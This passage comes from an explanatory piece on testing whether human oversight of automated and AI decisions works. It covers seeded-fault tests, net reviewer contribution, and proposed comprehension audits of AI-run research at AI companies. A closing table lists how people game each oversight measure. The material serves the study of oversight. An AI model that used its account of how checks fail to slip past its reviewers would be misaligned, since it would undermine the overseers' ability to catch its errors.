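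Who designs the tests also matters. Defense Daily reported on a later GAO review of covert testing by two TSA offices. The inspections office based its tests on the agency's risk assessments and produced good-quality results. The security operations office relied largely on professional judgement and could not ensure the quality of its results. The TSA was moving the security operations office's covert tests to the inspections office.

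A leaked figure from another set of tests was much worse than any of the projection scores. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* says an unnamed source told ABC News that undercover government testers had succeeded about 80% of the time. The report on the tests is classified, so the claim is hard to assess.

Even if it is correct, it doesn't contradict the 88% hit rate at the European airport. Threat-image projection tests only whether a screener recognises a weapon that is visible on the screen. The undercover tests also covered the scanning equipment and the checkpoint's procedures, so a tester could succeed because a machine missed the item or an officer searched someone badly. Similarly, officers at a benefits agency might catch 80% of planted drafts but never see claims that the software rejects before creating a draft. To test the whole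 process, somebody would have to submit an invented claim and follow it to the end.

### Measuring what the reviewer adds

A reviewer with a good hit rate may still fail to improve decisions overall, because she may also introduce errors into correct drafts. To measure the effect of review, an agency can randomly assign claims to the system alone, officers alone, or officers who review the system's drafts. Later, specialists who don't know which group handled each claim determine the right answer from complete records.

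Suppose the system alone gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong and officers alone get 40 wrong. If officers who review the system's drafts get 15 wrong, they improve on the system. If they get 25 wrong, they do better than they would alone but worse than the system would without them. A trial that only compared officers with and without the system would show an improvement in both cases. The second result should still worry an agency that relies on those officers as a safeguard, because their review adds more errors than it removes.

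In practice, the agency doesn't need to let the system decide real claims on its own. If it saves each draft before an officer sees it, it can later work out what would have happened without her:

reviewer's contribution = wrong drafts corrected − right drafts spoiled

Specialists can test whether review improves decisions by checking only the drafts that officers change, since the rest would have had the same result without review. If officers change 110 of 10,000 drafts, correcting 80 and spoiling 30, their review prevents a net 50 wrong decisions. Specialists can examine those 110 claims in a few days. The net figure is a much better measure than the override rate, which includes good and bad changes alike.

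The calculation doesn't show how many faulty drafts officers missed. If 200 drafts were wrong, they missed 120, but the agency would learn this only from seeded faults or a random sample of approved drafts. Like the hit rate, the calculation leaves out how serious each mistake is. If officers notice a pattern that leads engineers to repair the system, later drafts will contain fewer faults, but the calculation doesn't count this as a result of the officers' work.

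A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, cited by Gaube and colleagues, pooled studies that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency can't infer how its own officers perform from an average over many tasks, but the result is a good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer helps.

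None of these tests determines what score is good enough. Airports can set a minimum score, but the AI Act sets none, and Gaube and colleagues warn that criteria for complying with oversight rules are hard to make measurable. An agency could at least decide before testing what hit rate would make it reduce the caseload or stop using the system. If it waits for the results, managers with a long queue will find it easy to accept whatever number they get.

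### Comprehension audits for AI-run research

Seeded faults and later checks both require someone to know the right answer. That is difficult when AI agents do new research, because people may not yet know whether the result is correct. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often staff intervene in their agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure whether the staff understood the work. A researcher may intervene only because a program crashed, and ask the agent to try again.

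Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors with relevant expertise would work inside an AI company for an extended period and choose which contributions to examine. A contribution could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model, and it might include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

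The auditors would prepare in secret and call the team to a meeting at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble a doctoral oral examination. The team would have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. They would also have to disclose anything they had learned only after finishing the work, because the audit is meant to test what they understood when they approved it.

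Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how the team made its decisions. Someone must also be familiar with the main findings and how the team analysed them. Different people can answer different questions. Nobody has to explain the internal causes of a model's behaviour, since researchers in general can't.

A team would fail if it showed even one critical gap in its understanding of the work, such as being unable to justify a main design decision or explain how it reached a key finding. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team answers the questions about overall design but fails on a follow-up question. Less important gaps could lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing them.

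After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not be punished, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If teams would fail audits on a quarter of their contributions, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs.

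Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company. At about 45 auditor hours per contribution, auditors could check only a sample. The pilot would test, among other things, whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement wouldn't show that their grades are accurate, though, because the same confident speaker could have impressed them both.

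Bodkin and colleagues also concede that a pilot finding no gaps would be ambiguous, because either the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect when they don't. A variation on seeded faults might help. The company could include a few researchers who had studied the documents for a contribution but taken no part in the work, and see whether the auditors noticed. If these researchers passed as easily as the real team, the audit would be measuring how well people had prepared.

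A team could pass the audit and still miss its agents' mistakes, because someone can explain a program well and overlook a planted fault in it. The audit tests only one condition for effective oversight, epistemic access. A company would still need to plant faults to find out what its staff do with that knowledge.

People can game all of these measures, though some take more effort to game than others:

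| Measure | What it can detect | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or override rate | Reviewers who reject fewer items than are faulty | Change a few trivial details every day |
| Time per item | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Leave files open |
| Number of completed reviews | Items that had no reviewer | Sign in batches |
| Seeded faults | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Plant easy errors or warn the reviewers |
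| Later check of changed decisions | Whether reviewers correct more than they spoil | Change only the most obvious cases |
| Comprehension audit | Teams that approved work they did not understand | Cram beforehand or choose lenient auditors |
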